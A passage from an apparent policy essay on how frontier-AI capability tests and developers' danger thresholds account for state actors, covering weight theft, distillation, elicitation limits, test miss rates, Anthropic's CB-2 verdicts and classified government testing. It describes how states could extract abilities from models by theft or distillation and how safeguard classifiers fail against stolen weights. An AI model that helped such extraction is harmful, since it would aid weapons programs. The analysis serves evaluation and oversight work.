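Barnett and Thiergart point out that a safety case relying on such advantages also depends on preventing theft. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, summarises a Financial Times report of 4 December in which two people familiar with the matter said that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3 of five on RAND's scale for protecting weights. A company at level 3 can keep out criminal groups but can't reliably stop skilled hackers who work for a government. This is evidence that a state could steal a leading model, but it doesn't show that any state has done so.

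A state can also get part of a closed model's ability without its weights through distillation, which means training another model on the closed model's answers. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026), three US agencies said in September that six AI firms based in China had done this on a large scale with Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The firms hold the weights of the resulting models and can retrain them as they like. But these models learn from answers the originals gave, so they probably pick up less of what the originals refuse to discuss.

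A state that has the weights can also keep them for years and apply methods that nobody had thought of when the model was tested. The developer of a closed model can repeat its tests with the new methods and withdraw the model if necessary, but a developer cannot withdraw open weights after releasing them. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) therefore argues that developers should do this kind of elicitation before an open release, as OpenAI did when it tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as possible.

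The second premise is well supported for open-weight and stolen models. It is much weaker for a closed model whose developer can keep a state out, but security news suggests that few developers can.

### Whether more resources change the result

Some of the best evidence against the third premise comes from METR. If a state's engineers could get much more out of a model with a better scaffold, large companies would probably do so too. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared METR's general-purpose scaffolds with two coding products that Anthropic and OpenAI had optimised for their own models. It measured how long a task each combination of model and scaffold could handle.

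Neither Claude Code nor Codex clearly outperformed METR's scaffold. When METR resampled its data to estimate the uncertainty, Claude Code beat the scaffold in 50.7% of the samples and Codex beat it in only 14.5%. When METR raised Claude Code's budget from 8 million to 32 million tokens, the result barely changed.

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* compared three scaffolds on questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Excluding runs spoiled by a software fault, the choice of scaffold changed Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy on the harder questions by as much as 28 percentage points. The results went against the prediction that scaffolds would matter less for stronger models. For GPT-5.5, though, the gap on the same questions was only 6 points. The simplest scaffold also had different tools from the other two, which may account for some of the larger gaps.

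The two results are compatible because METR compared good scaffolds with other good scaffolds, while the GAIA study measured the gap between the best and the worst. A state's scaffold would probably perform only slightly better than a test team's good one, but it may perform much better than a poor one. Competent test teams can avoid poor scaffolds, so scaffolding is the easiest part of a state's advantage to remove.

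The premise is better supported for computing power, at least on long tasks. AISI found that the number of tokens a model needs rises roughly in line with the time a skilled person would take. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, a one-hour task takes millions and a week's work takes billions. A fixed token budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which are the ones a state program is most likely to care about. One of AISI's simulated network attacks would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens. A test team with a limit of 10 million would have seen only failures.

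The third premise is therefore well supported for computing power in hacking, but only plausible for private weapons data, which no public experiment has tested.

A state might also decide that getting the best out of a model isn't worth the effort. Barnett and Thiergart suggest that sophisticated actors may find it easier to pursue their goals directly than to spend heavily on this, as long as models don't greatly exceed human ability. They add that this changes if a model offers new abilities, large savings or automation on a new scale. Models are closer to that now than they were in 2024, and some state-linked users have already gone to some trouble to keep their access to Claude.

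Despite these objections, a negative result leaves open the possibility that a state could use the model. But it gives no reason to think that the model has a hidden ability, and a rule that treated every untested possibility as a danger would block every model.

### How far a negative result should lower an estimate

An official still has to decide what to believe after a negative result, and this depends on how often the test misses a real danger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the official sees a 30% chance that a new model would give major help to a particular state program. If it would not, the test has a 95% chance of a negative result. Let m be the miss rate, meaning the chance of a negative result even though the model would give major help. By Bayes' theorem:

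P(major help, given a negative result) = (0.30 × m) / (0.30 × m + 0.70 × 0.95)

If the test misses a real danger 20% of the time, a negative result lowers the official's estimate from 30% to about 8%. If it misses 80%, the estimate falls only to about 27%.

Of 1,000 imaginary models, 300 would give major help and 700 would not, and 665 of the 700 test negative. If the test misses 20% of the dangerous models, 60 of them also test negative, so 60 of the 725 negative results are wrong. If it misses 80%, 240 of the 905 negative results are wrong.

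| Miss rate | Estimate after a negative result | Estimate after a positive result |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8% | 87% |
| 50% | 18% | 81% |
| 80% | 27% | 63% |
| 95% | 30% | 30% |

At a miss rate of 95%, dangerous and harmless models are equally likely to test negative, so the test cannot distinguish them. At 80%, a positive result doubles the official's estimate, while a negative one barely changes it. Officials who disagreed before a negative result would have almost as much reason to disagree afterwards.

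A single test can have different miss rates for different actors. It might miss 20% of the models that would give major help to a lone graduate student and 80% of those that would give it to a weapons laboratory, because the laboratory can bring out abilities that the test team never saw. A negative result would then be fairly reassuring about the student but nearly useless for judging the risk from the laboratory.

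Repeating a weak test is of limited help. It would take about nine independent negative results from a test with an 80% miss rate to lower the estimate as far as one negative result from a test with a 20% miss rate. But teams that all lack the same secret data will tend to miss the same things, so their results are not independent. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) warns against a similar mistake within a single exercise. If an expert sends a model a hundred prompts, each based on the last answer, they count as a single trial.

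Kaur recommends estimating the miss rate with a positive control, which is a model known to have the ability being tested. Developers often build such models but almost never publish how often their tests detect the ability, and without that figure nobody can judge how much a negative result means. No proper control exists for state programs, because no outside test team has a model that it knows would give major help to a secret program. A developer could make a partial substitute by training a model on private data and asking a second team that lacks the data to find out what the model can do.

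Miss rates are also high when harmful outputs are rare. Kaur calculates that if a model gives no harmful output in 520 independent prompts, a tester can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about one in 174. But if the true rate is one in 1,000, the test will produce no harmful output 59% of the time, and an actor who makes 3,000 attempts will very probably succeed. The same test is good evidence about more common failures. If the true rate is 1%, 299 prompts are enough to keep the chance of a false pass below 5%. Kaur therefore rejects the view that safety benchmarks are close to worthless.

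Whether 8% is low enough depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Under Kaur's rule, an official compares the harm from releasing a dangerous model with the harm from needlessly delaying a safe one. If releasing a dangerous model would do ten times as much harm, the official should release the model only if the chance of danger is below about 9%. Of the two tests, only the better one can meet that limit with a negative result. If the harm would be a hundred times as large, the limit is about 1%, and a negative result from either test is not enough.

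### A capable model may not help a state

A model that genuinely completes a task in a test has the ability to do it, even if it fails later. But if a state can already do the task as well and as cheaply without the model, the success doesn't show that the model would help that state.

The same test result can mean different gains for different state hacking agencies. Suppose a model finds a serious flaw in widely used software in three hours, for $200. An agency that has known about the flaw for two years gains nothing. An agency that would have needed four people for three months to find it saves one person-year of skilled labour. An agency that would never have found it gains a new way into its targets.

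To measure this difference, a test team would have to know what each agency can do without the model. The team can recruit students or virologists for a control group, but not the staff of a foreign weapons laboratory, which keeps its abilities secret. Governments have some intelligence about foreign programs, but outside testers rarely see it. Goemans and colleagues note that governments may also keep hacking methods secret for reasons of national security. A test team may therefore not even know which tasks to include.

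Their template also has no good way to record help to a leading state. It counts a model as giving uplift if the model lets an actor perform at the level of a higher tier, for example if a non-expert performs as well as an apprentice. An agency in the top tier has no higher tier to reach, so a model could help it carry out twice as many operations, or the same number at a tenth of the cost, without counting as uplift. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge the gap and call for a framework that also covers larger and more frequent attacks.

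A model can also give uplift without being able to do the whole job. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that several moderate abilities may support effective action when people combine them in a suitable workflow. A model that can't carry out an attack from start to finish may still write most of the code for a team that can do the rest, yet it scores zero on a test that counts only completed attacks. This is a particular problem when judging help to states, which are the actors most likely to have such a team.

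Officials don't always need to settle the question of uplift before acting. *The Illusion of Evaluation* (2026) argues that one verified case of usable help with a chemical weapon may be enough to justify restricting access to a model. That is reasonable when the possible harm is this large and many people could ask for the same help. But the justification covers everyone who might misuse the model, and an official could accept it without any view on how much a state would gain.

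### What bounded tests can establish

Lower bounds are more useful when the test team publishes the test conditions, as *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* asks developers to do. A government can learn little from being told only that a model solved 40% of a set of tasks. If the developer adds that the model had 2 million tokens, one attempt per task and no fine-tuning, government specialists can judge how much the score could improve. They still have to judge how closely the tasks resemble real work. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a score of 60% on a set of questions predicts a similar score on other questions from that set, but attackers don't draw their tasks from a standard set.

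Comparisons between models can be more reliable than the scores themselves, because poor elicitation usually lowers every model's score. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* cites a study of 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations, in which changing the scaffold made absolute scores hard to predict but left the ranking stable. AISI compared seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on the same two simulated attacks at several computing budgets, which let it see whether one model was better than another at every budget or only at small ones.

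Even without secret information, evaluators can learn something about state use by comparing a new model with the best open-weight model. Every state can download the open model, so it sets a minimum for what a state program could already have. If the new model is no better after equally thorough elicitation of both, its release probably adds little. If it is much better, the comparison doesn't show whether its release would help a state, because the state may already have something better still.

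Comparing test results over time shows that leading models are getting better at hacking, though their current level is unclear. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of hacking task these models could handle was doubling every eight months. It later revised this to 4.7 months, and then Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 did much better than the revised trend predicted. Because both models solved almost all of the longest tasks, AISI's estimates for them have very wide upper margins. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that such trends can give reliable warning of particular dangers, since a dangerous ability might appear at the same time as the milder ability that testers were watching for.

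Negative results are most convincing for weaker actors, because a test team can match or exceed what those actors could do. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, assumes an adversary with a general scientific education and paid access to a commercial model, but no expertise in the field and no laboratory. Its tests use prompts based on material from experts and an automated procedure for pressing the model further, and most such adversaries would have neither. Ho and Berg similarly regard poor scores on biology benchmarks as a good sign that a model adds little risk from amateurs, but consider good scores highly ambiguous. A state program has the experts and laboratories that FUSE leaves out, and it may also have the model's weights.

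## How developers' danger thresholds treat state actors

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer's safety policy calls for stronger safeguards. Testers have to judge how much the model would help a state if the threshold concerns state programs, but not if it concerns novices.

### Which actors the policies mention

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) has counterparts in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, Meta's Frontier AI Framework and Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework. Companies revise these policies often, so the table compares versions dated 2025.

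| Policy | Actors mentioned for weapons | Actors mentioned for cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | People with basic technical training; moderately resourced state programs with expert teams | No formal threshold |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Novices making known threats; experts developing new ones | None: the threshold describes what the model can do to well-defended targets |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Actors with low to medium resources | None: the threshold describes severe harm from high-impact attacks |
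| Meta, February 2025 | Actors with low, moderate or high skill | None: one threshold is automated compromise of a well-protected company network |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Any actor seeking to develop and use such a weapon | Any actor seeking to carry out highly disruptive attacks |

Only Anthropic's wording mentions a state. OpenAI's upper level for biology would cover both government and university scientists, and a test team could apply it without knowing anything about governments. Google DeepMind's wording leaves out the leading powers and may leave out North Korea too. Meta's "high skill" describes people, so three biologists with doctorates might qualify without a laboratory or secret data.

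For cyberattacks, the companies mostly define their thresholds by the attack rather than the attacker. That is easier to test, because a team can watch whether a model breaks into a hardened network. But it leaves open whether a state could already have done the same. Anthropic's 2025 policy set no threshold for cyber operations and placed them under "ongoing assessment". By February 2026, according to Anthropic, Opus 4.6 had solved nearly every puzzle in one hacking benchmark within 30 attempts, and the company's existing tests could no longer track progress.

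### The European requirement to match attackers

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, requires developers that sign it to at least match the elicitation abilities of the misuse actors relevant to the risk scenario they are testing. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft signed the code that year, and Meta refused.

How hard the requirement is to meet depends on how a developer interprets the word "relevant". A developer whose scenario features a graduate student can meet it easily. If the scenario features a state weapons laboratory, the developer lacks the laboratory's secret data and can't check whether it has matched the laboratory's other resources. Read strictly, the requirement can't be met for states. A developer could still follow it in part by publishing which of a state's resources its test included and which it had to leave out.

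Anthropic had a similar rule. Its 2025 policy required researchers to show that they could not get dangerous results from a model "when given enough resources to extrapolate to realistic attackers". They had to consider scaffolds, fine-tuning and expert prompting, and to assume someone might steal the weights. But the overall assessment covered only "widely accessible" improvements, which Anthropic defined as those available to a moderately resourced group without large amounts of custom infrastructure or confidential information.

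Custom infrastructure and confidential information make up much of a state's advantage over other actors. So the same policy had a threshold about state programs and a testing standard that left out some of those programs' main advantages.

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, called for a sixfold safety buffer and for using 1% of computing power on elicitation. The company dropped both figures in 2024 because it found that specific methods could become outdated and thought the science of evaluation was too immature to predict how large a buffer should be. An official would need to know the size of the buffer to draw conclusions about a state from a test by a less capable team.

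### From state programs to scarce experts

Anthropic added its threshold for state programs in March 2025 and called it CBRN-4, after chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model would cross it by substantially helping the weapons programs of moderately resourced states that already have expert teams. The model could help by designing new weapons, greatly speeding up existing work or sharply lowering technical barriers.

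An appendix gave a narrower working definition, which a model would meet if it enabled people with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists to approximate a world-class, state-backed bioweapons team. So even in 2025, the definition used junior scientists as a proxy for a state's staff. This makes the threshold easier to test, but juniors and veterans may benefit very differently. A model could teach juniors a great deal that veterans already know, or make suggestions that only veterans could use.

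The wording changed twice in 2026:

| Date | Name | Who receives the help | What the model must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | CBRN-4 | Moderately resourced state programs with expert teams | Substantially improve their ability to develop weapons, for example by speeding up the work |
| February 2026 | Novel chemical/biological weapons production | Threat actors such as "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" | Significantly help them make and use weapons far more damaging than COVID-19 |
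| June 2026 | CB-2 | A well-resourced team | "Functionally substitute" for the scarce human expertise that is the main barrier to new weapons |

The later versions do not mention states. They also leave out nuclear and radiological weapons, the area where governments have the greatest advantage over everyone else. The June definition of CB-2 omits the February wording's comparison with COVID-19 and refers more generally to catastrophic harm.

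Anthropic still considered states after it removed the word. Its February *Risk Report* (2026) focuses on "moderately well-resourced programs" and cites a US government report as credible evidence that secret programs exist. It compares the AI's role in such a program to that of a team of world-class experts, which is already close to the idea behind CB-2.

The Opus 4.6 system card contains a probable reason for the new wording. Anthropic explained that it had a limited understanding of the threat actors and the abilities that mattered to them, partly because of restrictions on access to information, and that it could not easily say how a model's abilities would translate into real risk. A company with this problem can hardly apply a threshold about foreign weapons programs, but it can hire specialists and ask whether a model does their job.

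### The verdict on Opus 4.6

Anthropic used what it calls rule-out evaluations for CBRN-4. If a model fails one, the company takes this as evidence that the model is below the threshold. If the model passes, the company lacks that evidence but doesn't conclude that the model is dangerous.

By February 2026, Opus 4.6 was passing so many of Anthropic's automated tests for the threshold that the company judged them largely saturated and relied mainly on human trials and expert red teaming. On one set of creative biology questions, the model scored 0.603, while people with doctorates averaged 0.14.

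In one trial, participants who planned new biological workflows with the model performed about twice as well as the control group, but the experts didn't consider any plan broadly creative or likely to succeed. In another, people with doctorates wrote a protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus. According to Anthropic, those who used Opus 4.6 made an average of 5.6 critical errors. The company had decided in advance that an average of 1.8 or more would count towards ruling out CBRN-4. Red-teamers found the model useful for summarising research and generating ideas, but it presented good and bad ideas with similar confidence.

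Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 was below the CBRN-4 threshold, although less clearly than it would have liked. It warned that a clear rule-out "may soon be difficult or impossible" with its current methods. Zhang's summary, that Anthropic could not confidently rule out help to moderately resourced states, reflects this doubt but omits Anthropic's conclusion that the model was below the threshold.

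The 5.6 errors are well above the limit, so the trial is fairly good evidence that the model could not guide these participants to a sound written protocol. It is weaker evidence about a state laboratory, whose staff could find some of the errors by trying the protocol.

In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz thought the release was correct but that Anthropic's process was "breaking down" and was not on track to get the right answer reliably for Opus 5. He thought Anthropic no longer learned much from the formal tests and was relying on ad hoc overall impressions. He still considered every other developer's process worse.

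### What experts found in Mythos 5

Four months later, Anthropic had a stronger model, Mythos 5, and the CB-2 wording. Its human tests of the model included five teams of three, each with a biologist, an operational expert and a skilled user of language models. In a separate chemistry trial, seven chemists with doctorates used the model and three had only the internet. Anthropic also commissioned a red team from the consultancy Deloitte.

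The model's results were better than those of any earlier Claude model. Chemistry red-teamers rated its help at or near the level of a specialist, and occasionally close to that of a world-leading expert. Two biologists thought it matched or exceeded a knowledgeable specialist. Several experts told Anthropic that it had done work they would otherwise have asked a consultant to do. The strongest evidence for CB-2 came from an earlier round of the 16-hour crop-disease exercise, in which two of the three generalist teams outperformed every specialist team.

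The model also had serious weaknesses. It preferred complicated designs to simpler ones that were more likely to work, underestimated how small failures add up in biology, and sometimes noticed a flaw in a plan but carried on anyway. None of the five teams produced a plan without critical gaps. Anthropic kept the model below CB-2 mainly because of its weak original thinking and poor strategic judgement.

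Anthropic called the verdict "much less clear" than for earlier models and placed Mythos 5 near the threshold. It thought the model might already be able to replace world-class experts in a few areas, but it had no laboratory evidence on whether the model's biological designs would work. Anthropic rated the risk from new weapons as low but higher than for any previous model.

Two of the considerations behind the verdict apply less well to states. First, Anthropic discounted good results from short tests because AI often does worse in real work than in well-defined tasks. That is reasonable, but a state also has years to improve on what a short test shows, so an official assessing states would need to adjust the results up as well as down. Second, the company noted that getting the best science out of a model takes scientific skill, experience with language models and repeated attempts, all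 of which a state program can supply.

### A small panel for Mythos 5.1

Anthropic published the rating scale for Mythos 5.1, which was released in September 2026. The scale runs from 0 to 4. A score of 1 means the model's help is comparable to a junior specialist's, 2 means it saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields, and 3 means using it is like consulting a knowledgeable specialist. The biologists' median rating was 2, so they found the model useful to experts but not a replacement for them. Biologists who had tested both models rated Mythos 5.1 no higher than Mythos 5.

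The experts separately rated the scenarios they had developed with the model as largely feasible. Anthropic's own science fellows also tried to design a new or enhanced agent, but their plans were only marginally feasible. Anthropic reported that users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while others carried them forward.

The company again decided that the model was below CB-2. It cited the same two weaknesses as for Mythos 5 and added that the model occasionally misrepresented the findings of real papers and wrote laboratory plans that did not account for limits on space and staff. Better prompting helped somewhat, but the gaps in ideas and knowledge remained.

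The verdict is probably right, but Anthropic described ratings from only three chemists, and they disagreed sharply. One scored the model 0, while the other two compared it to a knowledgeable specialist. If those two each scored it 3, the median is 3 and the average is 2, so the result depends by a full level on which statistic is used.

No expert has yet given any Claude model a 4. If one in five qualified experts would do so, a panel of three would still have about a 51% chance of producing no 4s (0.8³), compared with about 11% for a panel of ten. A larger panel would make the absence of top scores much more informative, and Anthropic could afford one.

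There was also little independent checking. METR's tests did not cover weapons, and Anthropic disclosed no outside assessment of its CB-2 verdict. An assessor could have examined the unpublished ratings and transcripts and questioned the company, as SecureBio has done for one of Anthropic's risk reports. The red team also used an earlier helpful-only version of the model, and Anthropic suspected that the weaknesses were more pronounced in that version than in the released one. This modestly reduced the company's confidence, and the exercise may have understated what the released model can do.

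### Below the threshold but useful to a state

Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 was below the CB-2 threshold, but that without its safeguards it could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Both can be true because the threshold is about replacing a rare expert whom a team lacks, while a well-resourced team may already have that expert and use the model to work faster.

Suppose a project has ten steps that need specialist judgement, and the model gets each one right 70% of the time, independently of the others. A team that can't recognise the model's mistakes would get all ten steps right about 3% of the time. A team with specialists who catch and correct nine in ten of those mistakes would get each step right 97% of the time and complete the whole project correctly about 74% of the time. The model is too unreliable to replace the expert the first team lacks, but it could be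 very useful to the second team.

The second team already has the specialists, so it might have done as well without the model. The model could save it time, because checking an answer is often quicker than working it out. The trials of Mythos 5 are consistent with this. Anthropic found that the model's performance matched the user's scientific expertise, and judged that it could probably speed up expert teams developing new biological weapons and materially increase their chances of success.

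Several of the weaknesses that kept the model below CB-2 would therefore matter relatively little to a state, because experienced staff can correct the model's misreadings of papers and its optimistic schedules. The model's weak original thinking would matter more, because a state that wants a weapon nobody has built before may also be short of ideas.

Mythos 5 might have received a different verdict under the 2025 wording. CBRN-4 explicitly counted substantial acceleration of existing work, and Anthropic now expected the model to accelerate the work of well-resourced expert teams. On a plain reading of the main definition, the model was at least close to the old threshold. The working definition was more demanding because it required entry-level biologists to approach the ability of a world-class state team, and no trial showed that. Still, a reader who sees only "below CB-2" could easily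 miss that Anthropic expects the model to help the kind of actor its earlier threshold was about.

### Safeguards and theft

Anthropic judged Mythos 5 to be below the CB-2 threshold but still added biology safeguards. The public version, Fable 5, has the same weights plus classifiers that detect requests in restricted subjects. When they detect advanced biology research, a weaker model usually answers instead. Vetted researchers can apply for access to the full abilities.

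In February, Anthropic was unsure whether such restrictions would do enough good to justify hindering medicine and other life sciences. In June it decided that they would, because the model was near the threshold and might replace top experts in some areas. It kept the restrictions for Fable 5.1 as a precaution. This is a sensible response to an uncertain verdict, since developers don't have to wait for a few experts to agree that a model has crossed the threshold before adding safeguards.

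Classifiers do nothing against a state that steals the weights, however. The 2025 policy's ASL-3 security standard excluded state programs that specifically targeted Anthropic and about ten non-state groups with state-level resources or backing. Anthropic justified these exclusions by predicting that further testing would confirm that its models did not meaningfully increase these actors' ability to do harm.

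For Mythos 5, the prediction no longer held for well-resourced actors, but Anthropic kept the ASL-3 security controls. It acknowledged that a sophisticated, well-resourced state making a determined attempt could have a significant chance of getting the model's biological abilities without safeguards, for example by stealing the weights. Anthropic did not think states were prioritizing this, or that the risk was higher than for other models on the market, and it said it was working on stronger protection.

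The verdict on CB-2 therefore matters most for security. In its February industry-wide recommendations, Anthropic called for protection at roughly level 4 on RAND's five-level scale once a model could significantly help with new weapons of this kind. The December press report put Anthropic at or just below level 3. If the company had decided that Mythos 5 crossed the CB-2 threshold, it would have been recommending more security than it apparently had. This is a good reason to have someone outside the company check the verdict, though it is not evidence that commercial pressure affected it.

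### Whether a functional threshold avoids the problem

A threshold based on what a model can do has advantages. Anthropic can test CB-2 with specialists it can hire, without access to a foreign laboratory. A model that can do the work of a world-leading biologist is worrying whether the user is a government, a company or a well-funded cult, so the developer doesn't have to guess which of them will try to misuse it.

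Applying the CB-2 definition still requires knowledge of state programs, because it concerns the scarce expertise that is "currently the primary barrier" to new weapons. If a real program mainly lacks production staff who have worked together for years, a model could replace a famous virologist without removing the main obstacle. A model might remove the obstacle while scoring only 2 on Anthropic's scale if the program is short of competent assistants. People in government or in the programs themselves are the most likely to know what the barrier is.

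A functional threshold is also least informative about the most capable states. A country that already employs the world's leading specialists doesn't need a model to replace one, so a model could halve the time the country's project takes without meeting the definition of CB-2. The threshold fits much better for a moderately resourced state that has good laboratories but can't recruit such a specialist.

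The CB-2 wording avoids the difficulty of describing a secret program well enough to test against it, but it hides the difficulty of judging acceleration by leaving that out of the pass-or-fail decision. Anthropic partly makes up for this by discussing well-resourced actors in the text around its verdict. It would be clearer to publish a second judgement beside CB-2 on how much time a model would save a team that already has the experts. Anthropic could build on its graders' existing estimates of the working days a model saves in some exercises.

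## Testing inside classified government settings

Developers struggle to judge how much a model would help a state program because they don't know what the program can already do. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025), Anthropic described crossing the CBRN-4 threshold as raising a second-tier state biological weapons program to the level of a first-tier one. To test for that, a company would have to know what separates the two tiers. Some government employees have secret evidence about that difference, and they can test a model on classified computers with classified questions.

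A security clearance gives a test team access to weapons designers and state hackers, who can tell whether an answer would work or only looks plausible. It also gives access to restricted data, such as records of designs and experiments, which graders can use to check answers they cannot confirm in a textbook. Intelligence reports may show what a foreign program has tried, what equipment it has and where it is stuck.

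Classified intelligence can help testers estimate uplift, because outside testers have to guess how likely a state program is to succeed without the model. Suppose a foreign program has spent three years failing to solve one manufacturing problem. A cleared team that knew this could test the model on that problem. A model that solved it might help the program more than one that scored better on everything else.

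Even among people with clearances, agencies share secrets only with those who need them for their work. A warhead designer may therefore never see intelligence about another country's program, and the analyst who reads that intelligence may be unable to judge a design.

### The nuclear agency's work with Anthropic

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the US Department of Energy, maintains the country's nuclear warheads. According to the Department of Energy's *AI* web page, the NNSA also leads the government's testing of frontier models for nuclear and radiological risk.

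NNSA began red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024. The model ran in a Top Secret environment, which Anthropic believed was a first for a frontier model, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (November 2024). Bringing the model to the testers made sense because a well-informed question about a nuclear weapon can itself reveal classified information. The pilot moved on to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and was due to run until February 2025.

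After a year of red teaming, NNSA gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The agency prepared the list at a classification level that let it share the contents. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier that sorts conversations much as a spam filter sorts email.

NNSA had to protect secrets and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations, so they could not share their data directly. Instead, Anthropic took example prompts from NNSA and generated hundreds of artificial ones. It ran them through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, which checked them against the correct labels. They repeated this cycle to improve the classifier. In preliminary tests, it caught 94.8% of the worrying prompts, raised no false alarms and labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly.

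These figures imply that about 73% of the test prompts were worrying, because the only errors were missed prompts and 5.2% of 73% is 3.8%. The share is far smaller in real use. If the test had 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless, and the true false-alarm rate could be nearly 4% even with no false alarms on those 80.

Anthropic then ran the classifier on a portion of real conversations. It wrongly flagged some that were only about events in the Middle East. A second tool, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly identified these as harmless. The classifier also caught deliberately worrying prompts from Anthropic's red-teamers, who didn't know it was running. Anthropic said the classifier worked well on real conversations but gave no error rates for them.

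The 96% figure measures how well the classifier sorts conversations, not how much Claude could help someone build a bomb. Anthropic named the early models and described how it built the classifier, but it did not disclose the pilot's findings. The public doesn't know whether NNSA's experts got anything useful out of Claude, how many of them tried or how long they spent.

Keeping the list of warning signs secret makes sense, because publishing it would help people avoid the filter. It is less clear why the number of testers and their hours would need the same protection. Those figures would let other specialists judge how hard NNSA had tried.

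People with access to weapons secrets helped build a classifier that Anthropic could run without learning the secrets. It could catch a government scientist who uses an ordinary Claude account, but it can't monitor a weapons program that runs an open-weight model on its own computers.

### The Frontier Model Forum's narrower question

Anthropic planned to share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI companies. In 2025, experts at workshops held by the Forum and the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation warned that progress was difficult without nuclear expertise and highly classified information. The Forum's *Research Update* (2026) therefore focuses on the security of civilian nuclear sites and materials rather than weapons development.

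The experts were most worried about the theft of material usable in a nuclear device and about sabotage that releases dangerous amounts of radiation. They thought AI might help an attacker assemble scattered public information, plan an attack or deceive staff, but they considered physical access to material a bigger obstacle than knowledge. The Forum therefore suggests that strengthening the protection of nuclear sites may do more good than focusing on what AI models can do.

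This is a sensible choice for companies whose staff mostly lack clearances. It covers a danger that terrorists could pose, but only a small part of what a state might want from a model. A government with its own enrichment plant does not need to steal uranium, and its scientists may want help with design or production, which the Forum set aside. The research on sabotage is the most relevant to states, since one government may attack another's nuclear facilities, as happened with Stuxnet.

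The narrower question also doesn't avoid secrecy as completely as the Forum suggests. The Forum says this focus can effectively avoid the problem of classified information, but later acknowledges that much of the important information about site security is itself sensitive or classified. It hopes to design evaluations that don't need this information.

### How many of CAISI's evaluations were classified

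The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian agency. The Trump administration has renamed the center the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), using the president's preferred term for AI.

In May 2026, CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and announced that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reported that the models "will be tested in classified environments". NIST's announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, makes a weaker claim: the agreements "support testing in classified environments", which means such tests are possible. It does not give the number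 of classified evaluations.

The center's description of its job suggests that few of the 40 evaluations used classified material. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the center is to "lead unclassified evaluations" of capabilities that may threaten national security, such as those relevant to hacking and to biological and chemical weapons. It also coordinates with the defence and energy departments and the intelligence agencies, which could run classified tests themselves. The figure of 40 covers evaluations of all kinds, and nobody outside government can say how many used classified material.

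Unclassified tests can still draw on government expertise. Developers often provide CAISI with versions of their models that have reduced safeguards or none, and evaluators from other agencies may take part. A cleared weapons specialist among them can recognise a dangerous answer, even if they can't explain to the developer why it is dangerous.

Outsiders can check the details of published tests. In July 2026, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute jointly tested the hacking ability of Kimi K3, shortly before Moonshot was due to publish its weights. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes 41 tasks in which a model had to turn a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine into an attack. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model at hacking. Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its own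 choosing on the target, the most serious outcome, while the strongest models did so in an average of 20 tasks. The institutes warned that their overall estimate for Kimi K3 was less certain than for other models because it came from this one benchmark.

### CAISI and the UK institute in late 2026

Publications like this one became rarer. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relayed a Wall Street Journal report that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government implemented a new executive order. On 26 June, the Republican senator Ted Budd (2026) wrote to two White House officials about such reports. The pause was evidently incomplete, because the Kimi K3 assessment came out a month later.

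By November, CAISI had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent head, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Two former officials said the White House had asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear politics will influence the center's findings, while others think being closer to the president could bring it more money and attention.

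The UK AI Security Institute has more money, but its access to models is less certain. In September, Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that neither company would let the institute test its new models. This was Anthropic's second such refusal within a month. The institute published range results for two OpenAI models in December, so OpenAI's refusal did not permanently end their cooperation.

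As a government body, the institute can work with the defence and intelligence services more easily than a private tester. But a security clearance doesn't give a test team access to an American company's unreleased model. If the company refuses access, even a team with excellent classified information has to wait for the public release, when its findings can no longer delay the launch.

### The NSA's classified cyber review

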